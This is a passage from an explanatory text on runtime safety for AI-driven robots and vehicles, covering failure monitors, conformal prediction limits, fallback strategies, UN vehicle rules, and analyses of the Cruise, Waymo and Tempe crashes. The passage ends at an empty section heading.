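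| Disagreement between sensors | Distances from a camera and a laser scanner | An object that neither sensor detects |
| Disagreement between models | Predictions from separately trained networks | A mistake that all the networks learned from the same data |
| Distance from the training data | The current image and the training images | A familiar-looking scene that the model misjudges |
| Stale input | The age of a reading and a set limit | A frozen image that arrives with a new timestamp |
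| Mismatch between commanded and observed motion | The expected movement and the one that sensors record | A mistake that doesn't affect the movement, such as confusing bleach with juice |

Disagreement between sources also doesn't show which one is wrong. If one oven thermometer reads 180°C and another reads 210°C, the controller can only be cautious and assume the higher figure.

A network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor calculates how far this list is from those of the training images. An unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous. The household robot may handle a cup of a new colour well, in which case the monitor would stop it unnecessarily. The monitor could also miss a hazard, because a dark cloth in the oven might look much like the empty ovens in the training images.

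The acceptable age of a reading depends on how fast the thing being measured changes. When a vehicle approaches a parked van at 10 metres a second, an image that is 0.3 seconds old shows the van 3 metres farther away than it is. An oven's temperature barely changes in that time.

Another network can learn to predict failure from the recommender's internal numbers. *AEGIS* (2026) cites an AUROC of 72 to 93 percent for one such detector, SAFE, on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 50 percent. AUROC doesn't measure whether the warning comes in time. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), 83 percent of sudden jumps in predicted failure came after the robot's estimated chance of recovery had fallen to 10 percent or less. Gradual rises were more informative.

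### Checking camera images against the arm's movements

Yu, Wang and colleagues built a monitor that compares a robot's commanded motion with its observed motion (*ActFovea*, 2026). It uses the robot's joint positions and recent commands to calculate where the gripper should appear in the camera images. If the arm has moved but the images haven't changed, the images are probably old. The monitor then classifies the fault. For faults it classes as recoverable, it can correct the image, slow the movement or make the robot look again sooner, and it tests the resulting actions before the robot carries them out. If the images have frozen, it stops the arm.

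The team tested the monitor on π0 in 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 attempts for each method and fault. The faults were a chequered patch on the images, a delay of three frames, and a smooth distortion of the proposed movements. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Condition | No monitor | Timestamp check only | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Distorted movements | 83.1% | 84.9% | 90.1% |
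| Delayed images | 76.2% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Patch on images | 49.3% | 48.5% | 90.3% |

The timestamp check paused the robot whenever images were late, so under a constant delay the robot never finished a task. ActFovea estimated the delay and corrected for it. When the robot's movements were distorted, making it replan more often scored 89.9 percent, almost as high as ActFovea.

In a fourth test, the cameras kept repeating one old image. Without a monitor, the robot had no protective stop and failed in 96.95 percent of attempts. ActFovea stopped it safely in all 2,000 attempts, on average two small movements after detection. When the researchers removed the stopping mechanism, the robot made about 259 movements after detection. The timestamp check paused the robot at 96.55 percent of its decisions but never formally ended an attempt. The researchers counted every attempt with this check as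 an unprotected failure, which probably overstates the danger.

Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea on the kinds of fault they designed it for, so the results don't show how it would handle other kinds. They also don't claim that it prevents collisions. Stopping the arm keeps it from acting on old images, but a person could still walk into it.

### Using past errors to set a limit

The section on safety filters described a robot whose distance sensor read up to 0.3 metres too high. Engineers who knew this limit on the error could subtract it from every reading. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deriving such a limit from past runs.

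Suppose an engineer records the largest distance error in each of 99 runs, and the 95th smallest of these errors is 0.3 metres. The largest error in the next run will then be no more than 0.3 metres with at least 95 percent probability.

To see why, add the next run's error to the list, making 100. If the next run is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It can exceed the 95th smallest of the old errors only by taking one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 in 100. In general, for *n* past runs and an accepted failure rate *α*, the engineer uses the *k*th smallest error, where

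*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the method doesn't require knowing how the errors are distributed. It works equally well for a simple sensor and a large neural network.

Very low failure rates require a lot of data, because *k* can't be larger than *n*. A limit that fails at most once in 1,000 runs requires at least 999 past runs, and one that fails at most once in a million requires 999,999. The 95 percent also applies to each run separately, so a robot that makes 20 runs a day could exceed its limit about once a day on average.

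### When past runs are a poor guide

The calculation assumes that past and future runs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If the robot moves to a house with glass tables, its next error may be much more likely to rank in the top five. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the environment or in operators' behaviour as reasons such guarantees may not hold in use. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) sets a limit using 100 robots and excludes from its guarantee any robot with damage beyond the range found in those 100.

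One response is to loosen the limit as the data age. *CERT-FLOW* (Attri) does this for a robot planning routes over terrain that changes after the robot maps it. It gives old observations less weight and adds a correction for their age, so the user can see that the guarantee has weakened.

Even if the runs are exchangeable, the guarantee is an average. Suppose the taxi makes 1,000 trips under the illustrative conditions below.

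| Conditions | Trips | Trips that exceed the error limit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| Low sun | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All trips | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |

The limit holds on 95.1 percent of trips overall but on only 40 percent of those in low sun, where an accurate limit matters most. Engineers can calculate a separate limit for low sun only if they already know that low sun is a problem, and they need at least 19 low-sun trips for a 95 percent guarantee.

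The 95 percent is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected. A set with unusually small errors would give a limit that is too tight. About nine times in ten, the true success rate of a limit calculated this way is between 91 and 98 percent.

Many robot monitors use conformal prediction to limit false alarms rather than missed dangers. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses successful runs to set its alarm threshold, so that at most a chosen share of future successful runs trigger an alarm. A monitor that never sounded an alarm would satisfy this guarantee. To limit missed dangers, engineers need examples of danger. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* combines conformal prediction with a simulator and needs as few as 1/*ε* examples to keep the share of dangers without a warning below *ε*. *Conformal Preemption of Failures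 in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) also lets the user choose how far ahead the warning must come.

### How long to wait before falling back

Conformal prediction can also help decide whether a brief fault is worth waiting out. Suppose the taxi's laser scanner sometimes cuts out and usually recovers by itself (the figures here are illustrative). Engineers sort 99 past interruptions by length, and the 95th shortest lasted 0.4 seconds. If the taxi waits 0.4 seconds before falling back, at least 95 percent of similar interruptions should end without an unnecessary stop.

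The taxi may not have that long. If the scanner confirmed 16 metres of clear road before it cut out, and the taxi needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s, it has 3.5 metres to spare. It must start braking within 0.35 seconds, even though some interruptions would have ended a moment later. At 9 m/s it would need only 10.1 metres to stop and could wait 0.65 seconds. Slowing slightly at the start of an interruption can therefore avoid a full stop, as long as nothing enters the clear stretch of road.

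*Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (2026) sets similar deadlines for machines that act on predictions between sensor readings. It aims for at most a 15 percent chance that the prediction error exceeds the tolerance at any point before the next reading. A taxi would need a much stricter target.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Engineers also have to choose how high a danger score must be to trigger an alarm. The table shows illustrative results for a monitor that scores 100 dangerous recommendations and 10,000 safe ones.

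| Alarm threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 200 | 31% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 20 | 78% |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold catches 8 more dangers but causes 800 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a missed danger does more than 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for the oven, where a false alarm might only mean asking the owner to look inside, but in the taxi a false alarm could mean hard braking in traffic.

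The number of false alarms also depends on how many recommendations the system makes. The taxi's recommender makes ten a second, or 36,000 an hour. At the medium threshold, which has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the monitor would raise about 720 false alarms an hour. Engineers could reduce these by requiring a warning to persist for several cycles, but this would delay the response to real dangers.

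A late alarm may be no better than a missed one, so Or proposes counting how many interventions come before the machine is committed to the action. If the alarms for 20 of the 90 dangers caught at the medium threshold came too late, the monitor would have prevented no more harm than one that caught 70 in time. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting a robot's collision rate together with how often it falls back.

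A monitor that looks further ahead can warn earlier, but the effect on false alarms is hard to predict. In fault-free driving simulations reported in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the false-rejection rate rose from 1 percent when the monitor looked one step ahead to 11 percent at six steps, then fell to 2 percent at eight.

### Why noticing danger does not identify a safe action

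Suppose a household robot is reaching for a cup beside a vase. A monitor can correctly give the situation a high danger score because the vase is close. To choose a safe movement, the robot has to distinguish between several similar paths, one of which might miss the vase by a few millimetres. If the monitor gives all the paths the same high score, it cannot help the robot choose between them.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in simulation. Because a vision-language-action model's output is partly random, it could produce 16 different short sequences of movements at each decision. A filter tried the first sequence in an exact copy of the simulation. If the sequence broke a safety limit, for example by pushing another object more than 5 millimetres, the filter tried the other 15 and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 were unsafe,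 it also tried lifting the gripper. On one group of tasks, the filter raised π0.5's share of safe attempts from 70.5 to 94.0 percent, while its task completion rate fell from 88.0 to 83.0 percent.

A real robot has no exact copy of the world, so Bolla also trained six networks to predict whether a sequence would break a limit. Five received the proposed movements and scored an AUROC of 77.8 to 86.4 percent when they compared sequences from different decisions. The sixth received only the state of the scene, yet also scored 86.4 percent. The networks had evidently learned to recognise dangerous scenes. When the first five had to rank the 16 sequences available at a single decision, their AUROC was 55.1 to 56.0 percent, barely better than guessing.

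When the first sequence was unsafe but a safe one existed, the best network picked a safe one 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a random choice. Better training data might improve this. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe sequences, so the networks had few chances to learn the difference.

Choosing a safe alternative also requires more accurate measurements than detecting an unsafe proposal. On another group of tasks, Bolla added errors to the object positions that the exact simulation used. With a median error of 2.35 millimetres, the filter still detected unsafe proposals with an AUROC of 95 percent. But it chose a safe alternative in only 61 percent of cases, down from 100 percent without the added errors. A random choice was safe in 28 percent of cases.

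In 43 to 44 percent of the decisions where π0.5's first proposal was unsafe, all 64 sequences that Bolla sampled were also unsafe. A simpler filter skipped the ranking and tried lifting the gripper whenever the first proposal was unsafe. Its safety rate came within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on one group of tasks and within 3.5 points on the other. Both filters relied on the exact simulation, which took 5 to 8 seconds to respond to an unsafe proposal, but the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer whose monitor can only detect danger may gain more from a good fallback than from asking the recommender for more alternatives.

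## Choosing what the machine does when a recommendation is refused

A fallback is what the machine does when the checker refuses a recommendation or the recommender fails. Lifting the gripper is a good fallback for a robot arm working over a table. No single movement is safe everywhere for a driverless taxi in traffic, so its engineers need several fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them.

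### Six fallbacks, from least to most disruptive

The table uses the taxi from the previous section, which is travelling at 10 m/s when its laser scanner cuts out. The taxi has confirmed 16 metres of clear road and can brake at 4 m/s² (all figures are illustrative).

| Fallback | What must still work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last safe action | The stored plan, steering and brakes | 0.35 seconds before the taxi must brake |
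| Slow down | Brakes, steering and a speed sensor | About 2 seconds before the final stop must begin, if the taxi first slows to 5 m/s |
| Hand over to a trusted controller | A separate computer with its own power and readings, able to command the motors | 0.35 seconds, if all the controller can do is brake |
| Leave the hazard | Steering, brakes, power and a view of the surroundings throughout | 20 seconds to reach a lay-by 100 metres away at 5 m/s |
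| Stop | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in lane | 2.5 seconds to come to rest |
| Cut power | One switch, and brakes that work without power | Immediate, but the taxi rolls until the brakes stop it |

Slowing down gains time because braking distance falls with the square of speed. Braking from 10 to 5 m/s takes 1.25 seconds and 9.4 metres. The taxi then needs 3.1 metres to stop, which leaves 3.5 metres to spare, or another 0.7 seconds at the lower speed. The scanner therefore has more than five times as long to recover as it would if the taxi stayed at 10 m/s.

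An oven has minutes, rather than fractions of a second, to respond when a recommendation is refused. If its thermometer works, it can hold the last accepted temperature until a local timer runs out. Its trusted controller is an ordinary thermostat, and a single relay can cut the power.

Engineers can't simply follow the order of the table. Leaving the hazard disrupts the journey less than stopping on the spot, but it requires more working parts than any other choice. If the steering has failed, the taxi has to skip this option. Each fallback must also leave the next one available, so a taxi that loses its main power halfway to the lay-by must still be able to brake. The ISO (2024) standard on such manoeuvres for automated vehicles gives control strategies and tests for only the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A second part, on stopping at the roadside, is still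 a draft.

### When stopping causes harm

Other vehicles can hit a stationary taxi. As an illustration, suppose a driver comes round a motorway bend at 30 m/s and sees the taxi stopped in the lane 100 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs 120 metres to stop, so it hits the taxi at about 15 m/s. On a city street at 14 m/s, the same driver would need 37 metres and would stop easily.

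Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, see a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane, and regard the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to leave it. But moving a faulty car is also dangerous. It could swerve into a faster lane, a remote operator could lose the connection halfway, or the movement could surprise drivers who expected the car to stay still.

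A household robot can cause harm by stopping too sharply. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) cites a test in which a Franka research arm carried water. When the controller did not account for the liquid's motion, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. Accounting for that motion lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds and reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees. If the water were boiling, a spill from the quicker stop could scald the person the robot had stopped to protect.

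A two-legged robot falls within a second or two of losing power, so its fallback has to be a powered movement such as crouching, with enough battery in reserve to finish the movement.

Switching off a heating system is harmless in summer, but in a hard frost a house might cool from 18°C to 5°C in about a day, and pipes in the outer walls could freeze sooner (illustrative figures). A day is enough time to alert an owner who is at work, but not one who is abroad. If the heating recommender fails, a simple thermostat should therefore keep the house above a minimum temperature without needing the internet.

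### Keeping a safe continuation available

Refusing a recommendation doesn't control a movement that has already started, so Tsai and colleagues argue that a household robot must always have at least one safe continuation available, rather than look for one when danger appears. The robot must also recheck its fallback whenever its load or surroundings change, because the change may have made the fallback unsafe.

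A robot might deliver an empty container on one trip and a container full of water on the next. If someone steps in front of it, its normal stop is fine when the container is empty but splashes the person when the container is full. Braking earlier and more gently would prevent both the collision and the splash.

The arm's stopping times give an idea of how much earlier a gentle stop must begin. If the arm slowed evenly from 1 m/s, the quick stop used with an empty cup would take about 37 centimetres, and the gentle stop used with a full one about 44. With 40 centimetres of clear space, a robot could stop in time with an empty cup, but with a full one it would have to slow down before anybody stepped in front of it.

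This extends the black-box Simplex design, in which the machine always stores a plan that ends in a safe state. Tsai and colleagues accept that such methods work when the model of the machine is correct, but worry that a new load can make the model wrong without the robot detecting it. A wrist force sensor could detect that a cup is full, but the robot would need another sensor to detect that the contents are hot.

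The duty to stay safe also continues after a task ends. If someone cancels a request while the robot is holding a full pot, the robot still has to put the pot down. Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe non-completion" for cases where a robot abandons a task but reaches a stable state without harming anyone. They want tests to count these cases separately from unsafe failures and unnecessary refusals, because otherwise a robot could earn a good safety score by refusing everything.

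Tsai and colleagues argue that greater capability won't solve this problem by itself, because a robot that reaches the limit of its ability may fail at its task but still be able to act safely. A robot that can't deliver a hot drink, for example, may still be able to set it down away from people. Their argument is convincing, but their position paper reports no new experiments, and the water test used a fixed arm. The paper therefore doesn't establish how much slower a robot would become if it always kept a safe continuation available.

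They suggest several ways to limit that drawback. A small, fast safety layer could react without waiting for the large model to finish reasoning. Software could also predict whether the fallback will still be possible a few seconds later. Both work only if they receive the right information in time. For example, a fast layer that receives no signal that the cup is full will choose the quick stop.

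### The mitigated risk condition

Under draft UN rules for automated road vehicles, a fallback should end in a mitigated risk condition, a stable, lower-risk state that the vehicle must reach when it can't continue. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, Regulation No. 185, to governments on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

Older texts use the term "minimal risk condition", which is easy to misread as "safe". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that such a condition is a safe state only if its risk is no higher than people have agreed to accept. For example, stopping in a motorway tunnel may be the least dangerous option left but still too dangerous.

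The regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal from the UN body responsible for vehicle rules, the vehicle should end up stopped with the parking brake on, and perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space. These places differ greatly in risk, so knowing only that a car reached a mitigated risk condition doesn't tell us much about how safe it was.

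The rules divide automated driving features into two types. An ADSF-1 feature relies on a fallback user, someone in the vehicle who must be ready to take over the driving. A private car that drives itself on the motorway but needs its owner to take over before the exit would have an ADSF-1 feature. An ADSF-2 feature does not rely on a fallback user, even if there are people in the vehicle. The driverless taxi has this type of feature, so it must deal with the problem without its passengers' help.

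An early draft of the guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, corrected this. With either type, a vehicle that leaves its operating domain must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules. How else the two types should differ is unsettled. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that experts preferred deleting an explanation of the differences to speculating about them.

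Basic questions about the mitigated risk condition were still open when the UN working group met in Sydney in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a catalogue of vehicle regulations, summarises a British paper with questions about how to define the condition and assess its risk, when to deactivate the driving feature, and what duties remain once the car has stopped. Four countries and a road-safety group also proposed stating explicitly that an ADSF-1 vehicle must fall back to the mitigated risk condition if its user fails to take over in time.

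The reporting rules are also weak. They require manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach the condition, but SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that they don't cover a vehicle that stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users while stopping. A regulator who counted only failures to stop could therefore miss the most dangerous fallbacks.

The rules also contain little about what should happen after the stop. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin point out that ISO's standard is stricter because it always requires human involvement. They found no detailed procedure in either document for getting the car moving again, and no procedure at all for removing a car whose fault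 remains.

To find out what such a procedure would have to cover, they listed nearly 30 reasons for a fallback, from flash ice to passengers interfering with the controls. Groups of up to eight people then worked through five of them, asking a series of yes-or-no questions about what might happen next. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. The exercise shows that a fallback may fail to start at all, though it gives no probabilities.

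Kröger and Brettin also argue that if a car could stop only in an unacceptable place on a road, engineers should consider keeping it off that road, even if it can drive there well. For example, a taxi company might avoid a long tunnel with no shoulder. This would reduce the area its taxis can serve, but otherwise an operator may have to choose between leaving a car in danger and moving it dangerously.

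### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Pulling over normally makes a car safer, but it injured a pedestrian in the Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, described in the previous section. The taxi stopped after hitting her. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Fortune (2024) reported severe injuries.

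According to Fox Business, engineers at the consulting firm Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Together these errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

The design was weak because the choice between moving and staying still depended on the software's interpretation of the collision, which the collision had just made unreliable. Although pulling over would have been reasonable for a scraped door in a busy lane, staying still unnecessarily would usually only have blocked the lane, while moving put a trapped person's life at risk. This favours staying still after any collision until a person or an independent sensor has established that nobody is under the car.

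Cruise changed its software in this direction in November 2023, when it recalled the driverless software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, closed its investigation in January 2025, by which time Cruise had ceased operating. The agency's closing record, *ODI Resume* (2025), quotes Cruise as stating that the updated car "would have remained stationary" in the October crash, but gives no figure for how often the new software would have left a car standing in traffic unnecessarily.

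The company's handling of the crash also shows why accident reports need a separate entry for the fallback. A law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video but didn't mention the dragging themselves. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. One reason it gave was that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement.

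### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

The Cruise crash involved one car, but a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected multiple Waymo taxis. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, and traffic lights failed across the city. Fortune (2025) described some taxis that stopped and failed to cross, and others that stopped in the middle of intersections, so that drivers had to swerve around them.

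Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but that a car sometimes requests a person's confirmation of its choice first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

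A backlog can build quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 people answer requests from cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes.

Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. It then began updating the fleet's software so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures with the city and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 of them had already received.

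The software update should help in the next power cut, because fewer cars will need to send requests. But Waymo published no figures for the number of requests, the waiting times or the cars that blocked traffic, so the 7,000 crossings don't give a failure rate. The update also addresses only one cause of a surge in requests, and a flood or an earthquake could produce a similar surge for other reasons.

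A more general remedy is to give each request its own fallback. The car could ask before entering the intersection, so that it blocks less traffic while it waits, and move to the kerb if no answer arrives within a set time. The UN group may eventually require something similar. A second British paper from October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests considering rules for how an automated vehicle should perform when it expects remote support and doesn't get it.

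Kröger and Brettin, who studied single private cars, warn that a road shoulder may not have enough room for several vehicles at once. If 50 taxis in a fleet each look for the nearest parking space, many will choose the same one. The fleet operator can avoid this by assigning spaces centrally, as long as the cars can still communicate. Each car also needs a rule it can follow on its own in case they can't.

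### A test plan for a fallback

The plan below covers the failures described above. The UN rules don't set a number of tests, but a European Commission proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) encourages the manufacturer to explain why it chose its scenarios and why there are enough of them.

| What to test | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Cause each known reason for a fallback, alone and in likely pairs | The right fallback starts |
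| Time limits | Measure the time from fault to stable state under the worst permitted conditions | Every run finishes before the danger arrives |
| Shared failures | Disable or corrupt each part that the recommender and fallback both use | The fallback still reaches a stable state |
| Many machines at once | Give a simulated fleet the same fault and delay or remove human help | Each machine stays safe without an answer, and emergency routes stay open |
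| Return to operation | Remove the cause, then bring it back intermittently | The machine restarts only after a new check and doesn't keep switching |

The number of trigger tests grows quickly. Thirty reasons, each tested in a lane and on a shoulder, on motorways and in towns, make 120 cases before testers vary the weather. Testers can prioritise cases in which the safest fallback changes, for example by keeping the scene the same but varying whether an impact came from the front or the side. They should also include false evidence, such as a frontal impact that the software records as a side impact, because Cruise's car made this kind of error.

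To test time limits on a household robot, Tsai and colleagues propose using water and a padded moving obstacle. The testers vary the load, the floor's grip, the free space and when the obstacle appears. They first measure when a safe recovery is still possible, then let the robot decide when to act and compare its timing with those measurements. They record contact, spills and balance. If a person has to step in, the testers count the result as a rescue, not a success.

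Duplicating a part doesn't protect against a fault that affects both copies. Kröger and Brettin cite nuclear power stations, where engineers learned that achieving extremely low failure rates required backup generators of different designs, not just more of the same type. Testers might cut the taxi's main power supply halfway through a pull-over. The taxi passes if a separate battery can operate the brakes and hold the vehicle still.

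Household appliances can also fail together. If a manufacturer's cloud service goes down, every oven that depends on it will lose its recommender at once, so each should be able to finish cooking on its own timer. Restoring the service can also cause trouble, because 100,000 ovens switching on 2-kilowatt elements simultaneously would add 200 megawatts of demand to the electricity network (illustrative figures). Testers can check that the ovens restart at different times or wait for their owners to restart them.

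Tests of the return to operation should check that the machine doesn't restart just because its signal is restored. The taxi needs to check again for people around and underneath it, because someone may have approached while it was parked. The robot has to confirm what it's still holding. After a long power cut, an oven should wait for someone to press start, since the food may have spoiled or the owner may have put something else inside.

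## Using people to approve, supervise or take over

Several fallbacks ultimately rely on a person. An owner restarts an oven, a motorist takes the wheel, or an operator in another city suggests a way around an obstacle. Whether this reduces risk depends on how much time the person has, what they can see and what they can control, all of which differ between four roles.

| Role | Time needed | Information needed | Control needed |
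|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | As long as it takes to check, while the machine waits | The proposal, and a view of the situation that doesn't come from the AI | Power to refuse or change the action before it starts |
| Watch and intervene | Less than the time left before harm, often a few seconds | A continuous view of the surroundings, and knowledge of what the automation can't do | Immediate override |
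| Take over on request | Several seconds, during which the machine still operates safely | A clear warning, and time to take in the situation | Full controls, handed over gradually |
| Advise from a distance | Seconds to minutes, while the machine stays somewhere safe | Current images with enough context | A suggestion that the machine can reject |

Approval gives a person the most time, but repetition makes them less attentive, as Google's cooling operators found. Suppose the connected oven makes three recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The owner will press start about 1,000 times, over most of a year, before a dangerous one appears. The display may then show the correct temperature for bread, 220°C, but not that there is a cloth inside. The owner can catch the error only by opening the door, so a useful approval step would prompt them to look.

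### The Tempe crash

Watching and intervening is harder, because the machine keeps acting while the person decides what to do. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s). Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact.

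| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Laser scanner switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
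| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator steers | Takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement as she crossed the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect this.

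Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay, and the software didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun. When it ended, the software still didn't brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that could prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

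That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console, where her phone was. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Phone records showed that a video had been streaming throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

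The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against inattention as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had also gone from two operators per car to one. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

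Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. According to Newsday (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers gave a different account, saying she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. On either account she wasn't watching the road, but if her lawyers were right, she was distracted by her employer's own software.

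### Why better automation can weaken supervision

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which a person stops checking a system closely because it rarely fails. Its review of earlier research found the same effect in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so an operator could complete many trips without seeing a dangerous mistake.

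An improvement to the automation can therefore make the car and driver together less safe, as these illustrative figures show.

| Distance between dangerous errors | Share the driver catches | Distance between uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 90% | 100,000 km |
| 30,000 km | 60% | 75,000 km |
| 1,000,000 km | 50% | 2,000,000 km |

In the second row, the automation makes a third as many errors, but the driver misses four times as large a share of them. In the third row, the automation is so reliable that the road is safer than before even with a poor supervisor. The most dangerous stage may be the middle one, when drivers trust the automation more than its reliability justifies. To tell which row applies, a developer has to measure how often drivers catch the automation's errors as well as how often it makes them.

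### Rules that check whether drivers are watching

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers cars that steer and control their speed but leave the driver responsible. Its introduction warns that the better such a system is, the less closely drivers are likely to supervise it. The car must therefore monitor the driver's hands and eyes.

In the regulation's original text, the car must ask the driver to hold the wheel once their hands have been off it for 5 seconds, or up to 10 if it can confirm that they are watching the road. If the driver looks away for 5 seconds, the car must show a visual warning, normally with a sound or vibration. It must strengthen this warning within another 3 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car has 5 more seconds to tell them to take control. It must start making a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the first strengthened warning. A driver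 who lets this happen more than once must not be able to switch the system back on until they next start the car. The time limits apply above 10 km/h.

A driver can therefore look away for up to 18 seconds before the car has to begin its stop. At 30 m/s, a motorway speed, the car travels 150 metres before the first warning is due and 540 metres before the stop begins.

This kind of monitoring is better at breaking a driver's habit of looking away than at preventing a crash in the last few seconds. In the Tempe crash, Vasquez's final look down lasted about 5 seconds, so under these limits the first warning would have been due at about the moment she looked up anyway. But on an earlier lap of the same road she had looked down for 26.5 seconds, long enough that the car would have started to stop itself. The regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away.

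A camera can measure where a driver is looking but, as the regulation acknowledges, can't directly detect whether they are thinking about the road. A driver with a hand on the wheel and eyes forward may satisfy the monitor yet still fail to notice a cyclist.

### What an eight-second takeover costs

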